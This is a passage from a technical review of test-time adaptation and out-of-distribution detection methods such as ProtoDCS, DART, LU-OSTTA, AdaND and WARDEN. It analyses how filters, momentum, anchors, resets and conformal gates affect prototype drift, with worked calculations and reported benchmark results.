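Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoDCS*, use two filters in sequence to adapt CLIP. They call an input's dissimilarity to the closest text prototype its openness score. The first check compares this score with those in a sliding window of 100 inputs:

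- If the score is below the 30th percentile, the input is a candidate for a visual cache of up to five features per class.
- If it is below the 60th percentile, the input goes on to a trial update. The first group does so too.

In the trial update, ProtoDCS adjusts a temporary copy of the prototypes to the input with one gradient step and recalculates the openness score. The second check fits a two-part Gaussian mixture to the scores in the window and treats the part with the higher mean as OOD. If the input more likely belongs to the other part, ProtoDCS can use it to update the permanent prototypes. Otherwise, it discards the temporary copy. ProtoDCS only uses the mixture once it has at least 100 scores.

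The second check is necessary because a percentile threshold passes the same share of inputs whatever the stream contains. In the CIFAR tests, the stream had 10,000 ID images and 26,032 OOD images, so only 28% were ID. Even with a perfect ranking, at least 54% of the images below the 60th percentile would be OOD, as would at least 7.5% of those below the 30th. (I calculated these shares from the dataset sizes; the paper does not report them.) A memory bank that stores a fixed share of every batch has the same unavoidable errors.

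However, the two checks are not independent. The trial update tends to make the input more similar to the known classes just before the second check, because it lowers a loss that falls as this similarity rises. Inputs that failed the first check keep their original scores. One gradient step may change the score only slightly, but the change favours admission. The cache has a similar bias. When full, it replaces its highest-entropy feature first, so an OOD image that CLIP classifies with high confidence can stay for a long time.

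On CIFAR-10-C, ProtoDCS reached an AUROC of 95.6%, compared with 90.3% for the best competing method and 81.6% for CLIP without adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, its lead over the best competitor was smaller, 76.7% against 74.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, ProtoDCS had the highest classification accuracy, but its AUROC of 58.3% was below the 62.5% of TENT, which trains on every input without filtering out OOD images. These comparisons are between complete methods with different losses and update rules, so they do not isolate the effect of the double check. UAPA's mixture-model variant comes closer to doing so, but it tests a single check on a different network.

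### Removing outliers from each group

DART, the detector by Lee and colleagues, first divides a batch into ID and OOD groups and then removes outliers. It scores each input by its relative distance to the two prototypes,

R(x) = 1 − d_ID/(d_ID + d_OOD),

where d_ID and d_OOD are the distances to the ID and OOD prototypes. A high value means that the input is closer to the ID prototype. DART divides the scores with Otsu's rule, which resembles the pruning rule in open-world test-time training but weights each group's variance by the group's size. It chooses the threshold that minimises

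ω₀σ₀² + ω₁σ₁².

Here ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of inputs on each side of the threshold, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances within each side.

DART then applies Tukey's fence, a standard test for outliers. It measures how far each input lies from its assigned prototype and finds the lower and upper quartiles of these distances, Q₁ and Q₃. It excludes an input from the new average if its distance exceeds

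Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

For the distances 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 12, the quartiles are 3 and 5, so the fence is at 8 and the input at 12 is excluded. This protects the average from a few extreme inputs but fails if many inputs are wrong. If the distances are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 12, 12 and 12, the quartiles are 3.5 and 12, so the fence moves out to 24.75 and all eight inputs stay. In general, once more than a quarter of the distances are large, they determine where the fence lies.

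The fence also fails to remove wrong inputs that lie close to the prototype, such as the foggy deer that landed almost on the bicycle prototype. If the distances follow a normal distribution, it removes only about one input in 290, so it may have little effect on most batches.

Lee and colleagues say that the fence makes the prototypes more reliable, but they report no ablation that removes it, so its contribution to DART's results is unknown. Their ablations vary the update speed, the correction of swapped prototypes, the network layers and the share of ID inputs.

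### A batch with no OOD inputs

Like the pruning rule, Otsu's rule always divides a batch in two, even if every input is ID. The calculations that follow are not from the cited papers. If the scores in an all-ID batch follow a normal distribution, the best threshold is exactly in the middle, so half of the ID inputs go to the OOD prototype.

Tukey's fence does not correct this, because half the batch now lies at a similar distance from the OOD prototype and few of these inputs count as outliers. If each update keeps 90% of the old prototype, seven such batches replace 52% of the OOD prototype with features of ID inputs.

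Otsu's rule can still misplace the threshold when a few of the inputs are OOD. Suppose 1% of the inputs are OOD, and their scores have the same spread as the ID scores but a mean six standard deviations away. A threshold halfway between the two means would separate the groups almost perfectly. Otsu's rule instead places the threshold 0.16 standard deviations from the ID mean and assigns 44% of the ID inputs to the OOD group, where they outnumber the real OOD inputs by 43 to 1. This happens because splitting the large ID group reduces the within-group variance more than separating out the few OOD inputs does.

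Lee and colleagues varied the share of ID inputs, using ImageNet as the ID data and iNaturalist as the OOD data, but did not test batches without OOD inputs. DART's AUROC was 96.5% when half the inputs were ID, 93.9% when 80% were ID and 70.3% when 90% were ID. They attribute the drop to having too few OOD inputs to estimate the direction between the prototypes.

In a second test, they started DART with five balanced batches and made its updates slower. AUROC was then 96.2% when 90% of the inputs were ID, and still 89.2% when 99% were. DART can therefore work with few OOD inputs if it starts on balanced batches. However, an operator whose stream is 99% ID would have to get those batches elsewhere, and without labels would have no simple way to check that they are balanced.

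After dividing the scores into two groups, a detector could check how much of the original variance remains within the groups and skip the update to the OOD prototype if it is too high. Dividing one normal distribution at its centre leaves 36% of the variance, compared with about 10% when dividing two equally large groups whose centres lie six standard deviations apart. DART has no such check, and the right limit would depend on the shape of the score distribution.

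The mixture model in ProtoDCS also has to label one of its two components OOD. That component may get little weight if the stream contains no OOD inputs, but this isn't guaranteed. UAPA's fixed threshold is safer because it allows the OOD group to be empty. However, UAPA also rescales uncertainty within each batch, which brings back some of the problem. The most uncertain input always gets a value of 1, even if all the inputs are ID and almost equally certain. Hu, Bian and colleagues varied the OOD share from 10% to 90% but did not test a stream with no OOD inputs. UAPA had the best combined result for classification and detection at every share they tested.

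### Filters centred on the old prototype

Many filters are more likely to accept inputs that are close to the current prototype. If the whole class has moved, the inputs closest to the old prototype are the least typical of the new conditions. A short calculation, again not taken from any of the cited papers, gives the size of this bias.

Suppose the features of a class are single numbers that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean was 0, where the prototype still is, and has moved to 1. The filter keeps only inputs within 1 of the old prototype, from −1 to 1. The share that passes is

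Φ(0) − Φ(−2) = 0.48,

and the mean of these inputs is

1 − [φ(0) − φ(2)]/0.48 = 0.28,

where Φ and φ are again the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. The filter discards half the data and makes a shift of 1 look like a shift of 0.28. If each update moves the prototype a tenth of the way towards the new data, it moves by 0.028 instead of 0.1. Every input in this example belongs to the right class, so the error comes entirely from the filter.

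A stricter filter makes the bias worse. If it keeps only the 30% of inputs closest to the old prototype, their mean is 0.12.

The prototype can still catch up if the filter moves with it. If each new round centres the filter on the mean of the inputs accepted in the previous round, the centre moves to 0.28, then 0.48, then 0.63, and eventually approaches 1. If the filter stays centred on 0, the accepted inputs always average 0.28, and the prototype stops there.

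After a larger shift, most of the inputs that update the prototype can be OOD. If the class moves from 0 to 3, only 2.3% of its inputs still fall within 1 of the old prototype. Suppose 5% of the stream is OOD inputs that now lie around 0, where the class used to be. Of these, 68% pass the filter, so they make up 61% of all accepted inputs. They then pull the prototype towards themselves and keep it from following its own class, as would happen with the deer and the bicycles in fog.

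Tukey's fence largely avoids this bias because it adjusts to the distances in the batch. In the example with a shift from 0 to 1, it would keep 99% of the inputs, with a mean of 0.98. But it does so by rejecting very little, so it would also admit many OOD inputs at the same distances from the prototype, which a filter based on distance cannot separate from the shifted class.

### Weighting unknown inputs instead of discarding them

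In *Learning from Unknown for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Rafi, Agarwal and colleagues argue that discarding every OOD input wastes useful information, because some OOD images resemble a known class closely enough to help a classifier adapt to new conditions. A lorry in fog, for example, might help a network learn how fog changes the appearance of cars. Their method, LU-OSTTA, therefore gives inputs different weights instead of filtering them out.

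It first calculates an input's energy, a score that is lower when the network's outputs for the known classes are larger. It compares this energy E with the mean μ(c) and standard deviation σ(c) for the predicted class:

weight = exp(−γ × [E − μ(c)]/σ(c)).

With γ = 1, an input with average energy gets a weight of 1, and one whose energy is two standard deviations above average gets 0.14. A second weight, based on the input's similarity to stored source prototypes, controls how strongly training pulls the input's features towards those prototypes. LU-OSTTA also refines its pseudo-labels by comparing the network's predictions with those of a copy that is updated more slowly.

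In the ablation on CIFAR-10-C and corrupted SVHN images, energy weights alone gave an AUROC of 79.9%. Adding the refined pseudo-labels raised it to 95.6%, and adding the prototype weights raised it to 98.6%. The last step also increased accuracy on in-distribution images from 83.5% to 89.3%. The complete method had a higher AUROC than every method it was compared with on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, although its AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet-C was only 62.3%.

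The complete method works well in the tests, but these results don't show that the OOD images caused the improvement, because no ablation discards them while keeping everything else the same. The prototype weights also come with a new loss term that applies to ID images, so the last gain could be due to better alignment of those images.

Some of the reported figures also conflict. For the energy weights alone, FPR95 is 39.5% in one table and 42.6% in another. On the combined measure of classification and detection, LU-OSTTA scores 88.7% with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. In the test of other mixtures, it scores 63.3% with half as many OOD as ID images and 62.9% with one and a half times as many. A drop of about 25 points on both sides of an equal mixture is implausible, so the two tests probably used different set-ups.

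Comparisons between papers are no more reliable. Rafi and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.5% on CIFAR-10-C for UniEnt, an earlier method that separates ID from OOD images, while Hu, Bian and colleagues report 92.2% for the same method on the same type of network. This 3.3-point difference is larger than the gap between UAPA and LU-OSTTA.

Weighting also does not solve confident mistakes. An OOD input whose energy is two standard deviations below average gets a weight of 7.4 when γ = 1, so it counts for more than a typical ID input. A filter would admit the same input with a weight of 1.

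Other methods use OOD inputs without treating them as examples of known classes. DART averages them into an OOD prototype, and UAPA trains the network to be less confident about them. LU-OSTTA's prototype weights pull some OOD images towards the known classes, which could help a classifier but makes those images harder for a detector to flag. Rafi and colleagues could test whether the OOD images help by using the true labels to set only those images' weights to zero and comparing the result with the complete method.

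## Slow updates, anchors and resets

Every filter lets some wrong pseudo-labels through, so many detectors also limit how far the admitted inputs can move a prototype. The most common limit is an exponential moving average (EMA), which moves the prototype only part of the way towards each new batch. Other methods tie the prototype to a fixed reference point (an anchor) or reset it to its starting position from time to time.

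When a steady share of pseudo-labels is wrong, slow updates delay the harm but do not reduce it in the long run. An anchor reduces the harm but also prevents some adaptation, and a reset removes the harm until it builds up again.

### Momentum delays a steady error

An EMA updates a prototype p by

new p = m × (old p) + (1 − m) × u,

where u is the average of the newly admitted features. The momentum m is the fraction of the old prototype that each update keeps. The calculations in this part of the section do not come from the cited papers.

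Suppose the features of a class average 0 and its prototype starts there. A fixed share e of each update comes from wrongly labelled inputs in a cluster at distance D. The average of each batch then lies at eD, and every update closes a fraction 1 − m of the gap between the prototype and that point. After t updates, the prototype's bias is

(1 − mᵗ)eD.

With e = 0.1 and D = 10, ten updates give a bias of 0.65 at m = 0.9 and 0.10 at m = 0.99. Both biases approach 1 as updates continue, reaching 0.5 after about 7 batches at m = 0.9 and about 69 at m = 0.99.

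Momentum also spreads the effect of a single bad batch over later batches. If one batch average is off by 1, the prototype moves by 0.1 at m = 0.9, and half of this error remains after 7 batches. At m = 0.99, the prototype moves by 0.01, but half of the error remains after 69 batches. Added up over all later batches, the error is 1 in both cases. The slower update is still safer if an error of 0.01 is too small to change any decision.

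### Lag behind a moving class

High momentum also makes a prototype slow to follow real changes. Suppose every label is correct and the class moves by v per batch. Each batch adds v to the gap, and the update then leaves a fraction m of the total. The gap stops growing when it equals

mv/(1 − m),

which is 9v at m = 0.9 and 99v at m = 0.99.

In the driving example, the fog moved the correct position of the car prototype from (9, 2) to (6, 3). If the fog thickens evenly over 100 batches, a prototype with m = 0.9 ends at about (6.3, 2.9). The foggy car at (5, 4) then scores 1.7, below the threshold of 2.5, so it is accepted. With m = 0.99, the prototype only reaches (7.9, 2.4), and the same car scores 3.3 and causes a false alarm.

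The lag can become permanent if only accepted inputs update the prototype. The detector scores each batch before the update, when the gap between the prototype and the class mean is v/(1 − m). If all the features of a class lay exactly at its mean, a prototype with a distance threshold of 2.5 could follow a class moving steadily by up to 0.25 per batch at m = 0.9, but only 0.025 at m = 0.99. A class that kept moving faster than this would leave the accepted region, and the updates would stop.

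Slow updates do reduce random noise. If the batch averages vary independently, the EMA multiplies their standard deviation by √[(1 − m)/(1 + m)].

| Long-run error in the prototype | m = 0.9 | m = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, compared with one batch average | 23% | 7% |
| Lag behind a class that moves v per batch | 9v | 99v |
| Bias when 10% of inputs come from a distance of 10 | 1 | 1 |

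The usual stability argument for an EMA concerns the first two rows. If features drift slowly and have finite variance, the EMA follows their mean, and the momentum sets the trade-off between noise and lag. But the EMA follows the mean of the admitted inputs, including those with wrong labels.

Hu, Peng and colleagues use a shrinking step size, which is equivalent to a momentum that keeps rising. As the step shrinks, each update adds less noise, but the prototypes lag further behind the test data.

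### Momentum and compounding errors

The share of wrong inputs is unlikely to stay fixed in closed-loop labelling, since a biased prototype can attract more of them. Suppose the share is e₀ for an unbiased prototype and rises by c for each unit of bias. Each update then multiplies the existing bias by

m + (1 − m)cD

and adds (1 − m)e₀D. The multiplier is below 1 whenever cD is below 1, whatever the momentum. The product cD therefore has the same role as the slope b in the impurity recursion.

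If cD = 0.5, the bias settles at twice e₀D for any momentum. If cD = 1.1, the bias eventually grows by about 1% per batch at m = 0.9, doubling every 70 batches, and by about 0.1% at m = 0.99, doubling every 690. This growth continues until wrong inputs dominate the updates. Raising the momentum gives an operator more time to notice the problem, but it doesn't stop the errors from compounding.

### Tests of update speed

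Direct evidence on momentum in OOD detectors is scarce. When Lee and colleagues slowed DART's updates on streams with few OOD inputs, they also gave it five balanced batches first, so the effect of the slower updates alone is unclear. Their standard test stream has only 100 batches. With m = 0.99, the starting prototype would still make up 37% of the prototype at the end, so a good result could simply reflect a good starting prototype.

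In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum ran a cleaner test on classifiers. A student network learns from pseudo-labels supplied by a teacher network, whose weights are an EMA of the student's. The researchers varied the teacher's momentum on 15 successive corruptions of CIFAR-100 and then tested the network on clean images.

| Teacher's momentum | Error on first corruption | Average error on all 15 | Error on clean images afterwards |
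|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 40.6% | 27.1% | 25.3% |
| 0.9995 | 43.5% | 27.0% | 22.6% |
| 0.9999 | 51.5% | 25.6% | 15.9% |
| 0.9999 for attention layers, 0.999 for the rest | 43.6% | 22.9% | 16.7% |

The slowest teacher did worst on the first corruption, where its error was close to the 55.0% of a network without adaptation, because it lagged behind the adapting network. After the roughly 2,500 updates that each corruption takes, the starting network still contributes 78% of the slowest teacher's weights, compared with 8% at a momentum of 0.999. However, the slowest teacher also lost the least accuracy on clean images. Using two speeds in one network gave the lowest average error, but only one dataset supports this.

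Amar and Lindenbaum also tested a stream of ImageNet images dominated by a few classes, changing the learning rate and momentum together. They counted a run as collapsed if its error on clean images afterwards was above 95%. Two of three runs collapsed at the fastest setting. Slower settings reduced the average error from 86.8% to about 48%.

The same paper's remedy, SCALAR, changes the pseudo-labels instead of the update speed. It stores the most recent predictions, 1,024 by default, and rescales them until every class receives about the same total probability. If the network has started to classify almost everything as a bicycle, SCALAR lowers the bicycle probabilities before the network learns from them. At the highest speed, this cut the average error to 48.1% and no run collapsed. With SCALAR, the error was 42.9% at the medium speed and 49.1% at the lowest, so once the labels were stable,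 very slow updates mainly held back useful adaptation.

SCALAR also stabilised EATA, the weight-updating classifier. With aggressive settings, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs without SCALAR and in none of eight with it. If SCALAR had no effect, the chance of all four collapses falling in the runs without it would be about 4%. Amar and Lindenbaum had switched off the penalty that normally keeps EATA's weights near their original values, so the collapses are weak evidence about EATA as published.

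All of these results are for classification on streams with no OOD inputs. Applying SCALAR to ID and OOD labels would require a target for the share of OOD inputs, and the operator rarely knows the true share. A 50% target on a stream with 1% OOD inputs would cause many ID inputs to be labeled OOD. A memory bank that stores a fixed share of every batch has a similar problem.

### Anchors give up some adaptation

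An anchor adds fixed information to every update. Suppose a share w of each update comes from the original prototype and the rest from the stream. In the long run, the prototype settles at

w × (original prototype) + (1 − w) × (average admitted feature).

The anchor reduces right and wrong prototype movements by the same proportion. With w = 0.2, the bias of 1 in the earlier example falls to 0.8, but if fog moves a class by 3.2, its prototype stops 0.6 short of the new position.

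An anchor can, however, stop errors from compounding, because it reduces the feedback from cD to (1 − w)cD. A loop with cD = 1.1 grows without an anchor. With w = 0.2, the feedback is 0.88, so the bias settles at 6.7 times e₀D. This is still a large error, but it no longer grows. (These calculations, too, are not from the cited papers.)

If the network itself changes during use, as in open-world test-time training, stored prototypes become outdated as anchors. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore store images instead of features. Before deployment, their method, DIPTTA, creates a small set of synthetic images for each class in two alternating steps:

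1. It trains a copy of the network briefly on the synthetic images.
2. It tests that copy on real training data and adjusts the pixels of the synthetic images to reduce its errors.

At test time, DIPTTA passes the synthetic images through the current network at every step and averages their features by class, so the prototypes always match the current network. It then trains the network to move each input's features towards the prototype of its pseudo-class and away from the others. It also uses the prototypes to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and gives uncertain inputs less weight.

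DIPTTA corrects the mismatch between old prototypes and a changed network. Detectors that keep the network frozen do not have this problem. DIPTTA's prototypes still represent the training conditions. If the synthetic cars show clear weather, the car prototype is where the current network places clear-weather cars. The pseudo-labels come from an EMA teacher, so if the teacher labels a foggy deer a bicycle, the anchor does not stop the deer from being pulled towards the bicycle prototype.

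### Text as an anchor in CLIP

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, combine slow updates with text anchors. Their classifier, PTA, starts the visual prototype of every class at zero and uses every test image to update every prototype. For an image to which frozen CLIP gives the class a probability s, the prototype moves a fraction

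1 − exp(−s/h)

of the way towards the image's features, where h sets the overall speed. With h = 10, a probability of 0.99 moves it 9.4% of the way and a probability of 0.01 moves it 0.1%. This is frozen-reference labelling.

The rule still gives confident mistakes a large influence. The deer that CLIP classified as "car" with a probability of 0.73 would move the car prototype 7.0% of the way towards itself, about three-quarters as far as a clearly recognised car would. PTA is a classifier and has no OOD prototype to which the deer could be assigned instead.

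Huang, Zhang and colleagues warn that prototypes made only from test images may drift out of the space that CLIP's images and text share. PTA therefore blends each visual prototype with a text prototype:

new text-anchored prototype = (1 − w) × (visual prototype) + w × (old text-anchored prototype).

How long this anchor lasts depends on what "old" means in the program. If PTA returns to the original text vector each time, the text keeps a weight of w. If it overwrites the anchored prototype after every image, as the published formula literally implies, that weight falls to wᵗ after t images. With w = 0.9, it is 0.5% after 50 images. PTA also adds frozen CLIP's probabilities to its final prediction, which provides a second anchor that does not fade.

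On ten datasets, PTA raised CLIP's average accuracy from 65.6% to 69.4%. Accuracy rose by 13.9 points on satellite images but only 0.7 on a set of common objects. Two competing methods that store individual features scored slightly below unadapted CLIP on those objects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that stores with limited room can discard useful images and keep wrong ones.

### Correcting swapped prototypes

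Because swapped ID and OOD prototypes stay swapped, DART checks for a swap at regular intervals. It splits the current batch by the classifier's confidence, as it did the first batch, and averages the features of the more confident part into a point q. DART swaps the two prototypes if both of these conditions hold:

- The ID prototype is more than twice as far from q as the OOD prototype is.
- The cosine similarity to q is lower for the ID prototype than for the OOD prototype.

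Suppose ID inputs lie at (2, 8) and OOD inputs at (8, 2), but the ID prototype is at (7, 3) and the OOD prototype at (3, 7). If the confident part contains only ID inputs, q is (2, 8). It is 7.1 from the ID prototype and 1.4 from the OOD prototype, with cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.99. Both conditions hold, so DART swaps the prototypes. The swap only exchanges their roles, so it discards no learned information.

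Lee and colleagues tested the correction with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and iSUN, a set of scene photographs, as the OOD data. The correction made no difference on clean images or images with Gaussian noise. Under shot noise, DART failed badly without the correction but worked well with it.

The correction depends on how well confidence separates the two groups. Suppose the prototypes lie on the two group averages but are swapped, and a share s of the confident part is really ID. If these inputs are typical of their groups, the distances to q are in the ratio s to 1 − s. The first condition then holds only if s is above two-thirds. By the same reasoning, it can hold for correctly placed prototypes if s is below one-third. s could be that low when a check falls in a burst of OOD inputs and confidence does little to separate the groups.

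In a balanced batch split midway between two normal distributions of equal spread, a share of two-thirds corresponds to an AUROC of 73%. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, confidence had an average AUROC of 73% on corrupted ImageNet images but only 62% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Confidence may therefore be too weak to correct a swap under many corruptions.

One of their results suggests that some swaps remained. With a ResNet-50 network, corrupted ImageNet images and corrupted textures, DART's average FPR95 was 24% and its average AUROC was 80%. If scores are normally distributed, an FPR95 of 24% usually goes with an AUROC of about 95%. Near-perfect detection on 12 corruptions and swapped prototypes on the other three would produce averages close to those reported. Other explanations are possible, but Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that poor initial labels may harm DART.

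### Periodic resets

The simplest way to undo accumulated errors is to reset the model. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) returns a classifier's weights to their original values every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. Between resets, the network is trained to make more confident predictions on images whose current predictions pass a confidence filter and differ from its earlier ones. This is the training rule of ETA, which is EATA without the penalty for moving away from the original weights.

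To test long-term stability, Press and colleagues built a benchmark called CCC, in which one image corruption gradually turns into another. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual ImageNet test. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Usual test | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| CoTTA: restores 0.1% of weights at each update | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
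| ETA: no protection against drift | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: penalises drift from the original weights | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb: resets all weights | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Comparing ETA with RDumb isolates the effect of resetting fairly well. On the medium version of CCC, resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. ETA had looked stable on the shorter test, so a test that ends before the collapse can fail to show it.

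CoTTA also restores each weight about once every 1,000 updates on average, but a few at a time, chosen at random. It was still less accurate than the unadapted network on all three versions of CCC. One possible reason is that the weights not yet restored keep producing wrong labels, which the restored weights then learn from. CoTTA also uses a different training rule, so the comparison doesn't prove this. EATA's penalty worked well here, but on another type of network, a vision transformer, its accuracy on medium CCC was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

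Resets should help a prototype less if its errors persist without compounding than if they compound. In the earlier example, the bias builds back up to its long-run value of 1 after each reset. With resets every 1,000 batches, it would average 0.99 at m = 0.9 and 0.90 at m = 0.99. If the bias instead compounds at 1% per batch, a reset every 100 batches limits its growth to a factor of 2.7.

A reset also erases correct adaptation. In the fog, it would return the car prototype to (9, 2), which is 3.2 from the average foggy car, so the detector would flag most cars again. A detector that learns only from accepted inputs might have kept up as the fog slowly thickened, but it could not catch up after a reset. Resetting such a detector during a lasting change can therefore leave its prototype permanently outdated.

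RDumb has a milder version of this problem, since the network can start adapting again immediately. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy just after each reset and notes that no single interval is likely to suit every stream. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) compared its own method, PeTTA, with resets at several intervals on four datasets. PeTTA had a lower error in every case, even when the resets came exactly at the end of each corruption, a precision that a real system could not achieve.

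*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) replaces the fixed interval with resets triggered by signs of drift, which it detects by monitoring the entropy of the predictions and changes in their distribution. On nine medium CCC runs of a million images each, it raised accuracy by two to three percentage points over RDumb. It still needs thresholds for deciding when to reset. The tests contained no OOD inputs, and in an OOD detector, a burst of them could change the same two signals and trigger a reset while the prototypes are still correct.

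## Labelling against a frozen reference

Anchors and resets limit the damage after a wrong label has moved a prototype. Frozen-reference labelling acts earlier, when the detector decides whether to admit an input. That decision does not depend on earlier admissions, so wrong entries cannot lead to more of them, and the feedback b in the impurity recursion is zero. The frozen reference still mislabels some inputs, and the detector keeps admitting these at a steady rate.

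### A detector trained on CLIP's labels

In *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of labelling in the same detector. Their method, AdaND, leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a separate detector, a single linear layer that classifies CLIP's image features as "ID" or "OOD". Frozen CLIP provides the training labels, counting an image as ID if its MCM score, the highest class probability, is above a cut-off. After ten training steps, the detector takes over deciding which images to reject, but frozen CLIP still labels the training data for the rest of the stream.

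The cut-off depends on the stream, because AdaND sets it by applying the pruning rule from open-world test-time training to the last 512 MCM scores. These scores come from the frozen model and are recorded whatever label each image received, so one wrong label cannot cause another. The mix of recent images can still change the labels by shifting the cut-off.

Cao and colleagues tested AdaND on a stream of ImageNet images in which half the inputs were OOD. Frozen CLIP scored 64.8% on the harmonic mean of ID accuracy and OOD rejection, and AdaND scored 73.1%. When AdaND's detector learned from its own outputs instead of CLIP's, the score fell to 41.3%, which Cao and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. On most of the other ID datasets, however, the detector's own labels worked better than CLIP's. Learning from its own labels can help when the detector is already more accurate than the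 frozen model, but an operator without ground-truth labels cannot easily tell whether it is.

AdaND also outperformed CLIP, which labelled its training data. A linear layer trained on thousands of images can average out CLIP's random errors, but not its systematic ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that AdaND may fail where CLIP detects OOD images poorly.

The same study shows how a feedback loop develops when a classifier filters its own training data. TENT, which trains a model to make more certain predictions, updated CLIP on the images that the model's current scores marked as ID. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the updated model rejected 70.2% of OOD images, compared with 91.1% for frozen CLIP. When Cao and colleagues used the true labels to keep OOD images out of training, the updated model rejected 88.8%. Few OOD images passed the filter at first, but their gradients were often ten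 times larger than those of ID images. As training raised the scores of OOD images, more of them passed.

Frozen labels did not protect AdaND from a stream with no OOD images, because the pruning rule always splits the scores into two groups. On such a stream, a version without further protection classified only 37.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 47.7% for frozen CLIP with the same rule. AdaND therefore adds a random-noise image labelled OOD after every eight inputs, which raised accuracy to 64.0%.

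The added noise makes detection worse when the real OOD images are harder to recognise. On NINCO, a harder OOD dataset, it reduced the share of OOD images rejected from 78.0% to 55.7%. This may be because random noise is so unlike the in-distribution images that the cut-off moves outwards, and the method then accepts less extreme OOD images.

### Conformal p-values against a reserve

WARDEN, the gated detector that Balachandran proposes, combines frozen labels with a limit on how many ID inputs can enter the OOD bank. It keeps a reserve of 1,500 ID inputs and a scoring function, and the stream changes neither. For a new input with OOD score s, WARDEN calculates a conformal p-value:

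p = (1 + the number of reserve scores at least as high as s) / 1,501.

If 14 reserve inputs score at least as high, p is 15/1,501, or about 0.01. A small p-value means few known ID inputs look as foreign as this one.

A new ID input is exchangeable with the reserve if shuffling it in among the reserve inputs would change no probabilities. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,501 ranks, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any fixed scoring function, even a bad one. A bad function gives OOD inputs large p-values too, so the detector misses them, but it does not produce extra false alarms.

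Exchangeability also determines what counts as ID. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the usual premise that an input is a true inlier only if it follows the same distribution as the calibration data. If the reserve was collected in clear weather, a car in fog is an outlier under this definition, even though the detector is supposed to accept it.

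The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they are all computed from the same calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If that set happens to contain few unusual cars, every unusual car in the stream gets a p-value that is too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that this dependence is positive and that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard batch rule, still controls the expected share of detections that are false. Their proof assumes that the test inputs are independent, which consecutive frames from a driving camera are not.

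### From p-values to a batch rule

WARDEN uses a batch rule that works under any kind of dependence, but it requires e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the input is ID, so a large value is evidence that the input is OOD. WARDEN converts each p-value with

e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9).

The rule, called e-BH, aims to keep the expected share of wrong admissions in each batch at or below 10%. For a batch of 64, it sorts the e-values from high to low and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least

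64/(0.1 × k) = 640/k.

The rule then admits the k inputs with the highest e-values, or none if no k qualifies. The table gives the e-value for a few positions relative to the reserve, and how many inputs in the batch must have an e-value at least that high before the rule admits any of them.

| Reserve scores at least as high | p-value | e-value | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 | 72.2 | 9 |
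| 1 | 0.0013 | 38.7 | 17 |
| 7 | 0.0053 | 11.1 | 58 |
| 14 | 0.0100 | 6.3 | More than 64, so never |

No e-value can exceed 72.2, because no p-value can be below 1/1,501. WARDEN therefore stores nothing from a batch with fewer than nine extreme inputs. The table and this minimum follow from Balachandran's settings but do not appear in the paper. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would admit a single input that scored above the whole reserve, since its p-value of 0.0007 is below 0.1/64, or 0.0016. WARDEN's protection against dependence keeps it from storing such isolated OOD inputs.

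Limiting the expected share of errors in each batch does not by itself keep the bank clean. Suppose a stream contains only ID inputs, and a gate admits one input in every tenth batch and none in the others. A batch with no admissions counts as zero errors, so the average share of wrong admissions per batch is 10%, which meets a 10% limit even though every entry in the bank is wrong. Balachandran makes the same point and bases the long-run guarantee on the number of wrong admissions instead.

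### A limit of 0.62 wrong admissions per batch

Even if every input in the batch were extreme, e-BH would require an e-value of at least 10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. An ID input reaches that level with a probability of about 0.6%, so a batch of 64 ID inputs contains an average of 0.38 such inputs. A particular reserve may by chance contain fewer high scores than expected. Allowing for this with 95% confidence raises the probability to 0.96% and the average to 0.62.

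The limit of 0.62 wrong admissions per batch holds whatever the bank contains, whatever the contamination rate and in whatever order the inputs arrive. But it limits a number, while impurity is a share, so the guarantee also depends on how many OOD inputs enter the bank. At 1% contamination, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 OOD inputs on average. If WARDEN admitted every one of them, impurity could still reach

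0.62/(0.62 + 0.64) = 0.49.

The next table repeats this calculation for other contamination rates. The last column gives the share of batches in a shuffled stream that contain at least nine OOD inputs.

| OOD share of stream | OOD inputs per batch | Highest impurity if all are admitted | Batches with nine or more OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.49 | Almost none |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.4% |
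| 10% | 6.4 | 0.09 | 19% |
| 50% | 32 | 0.02 | Nearly all |

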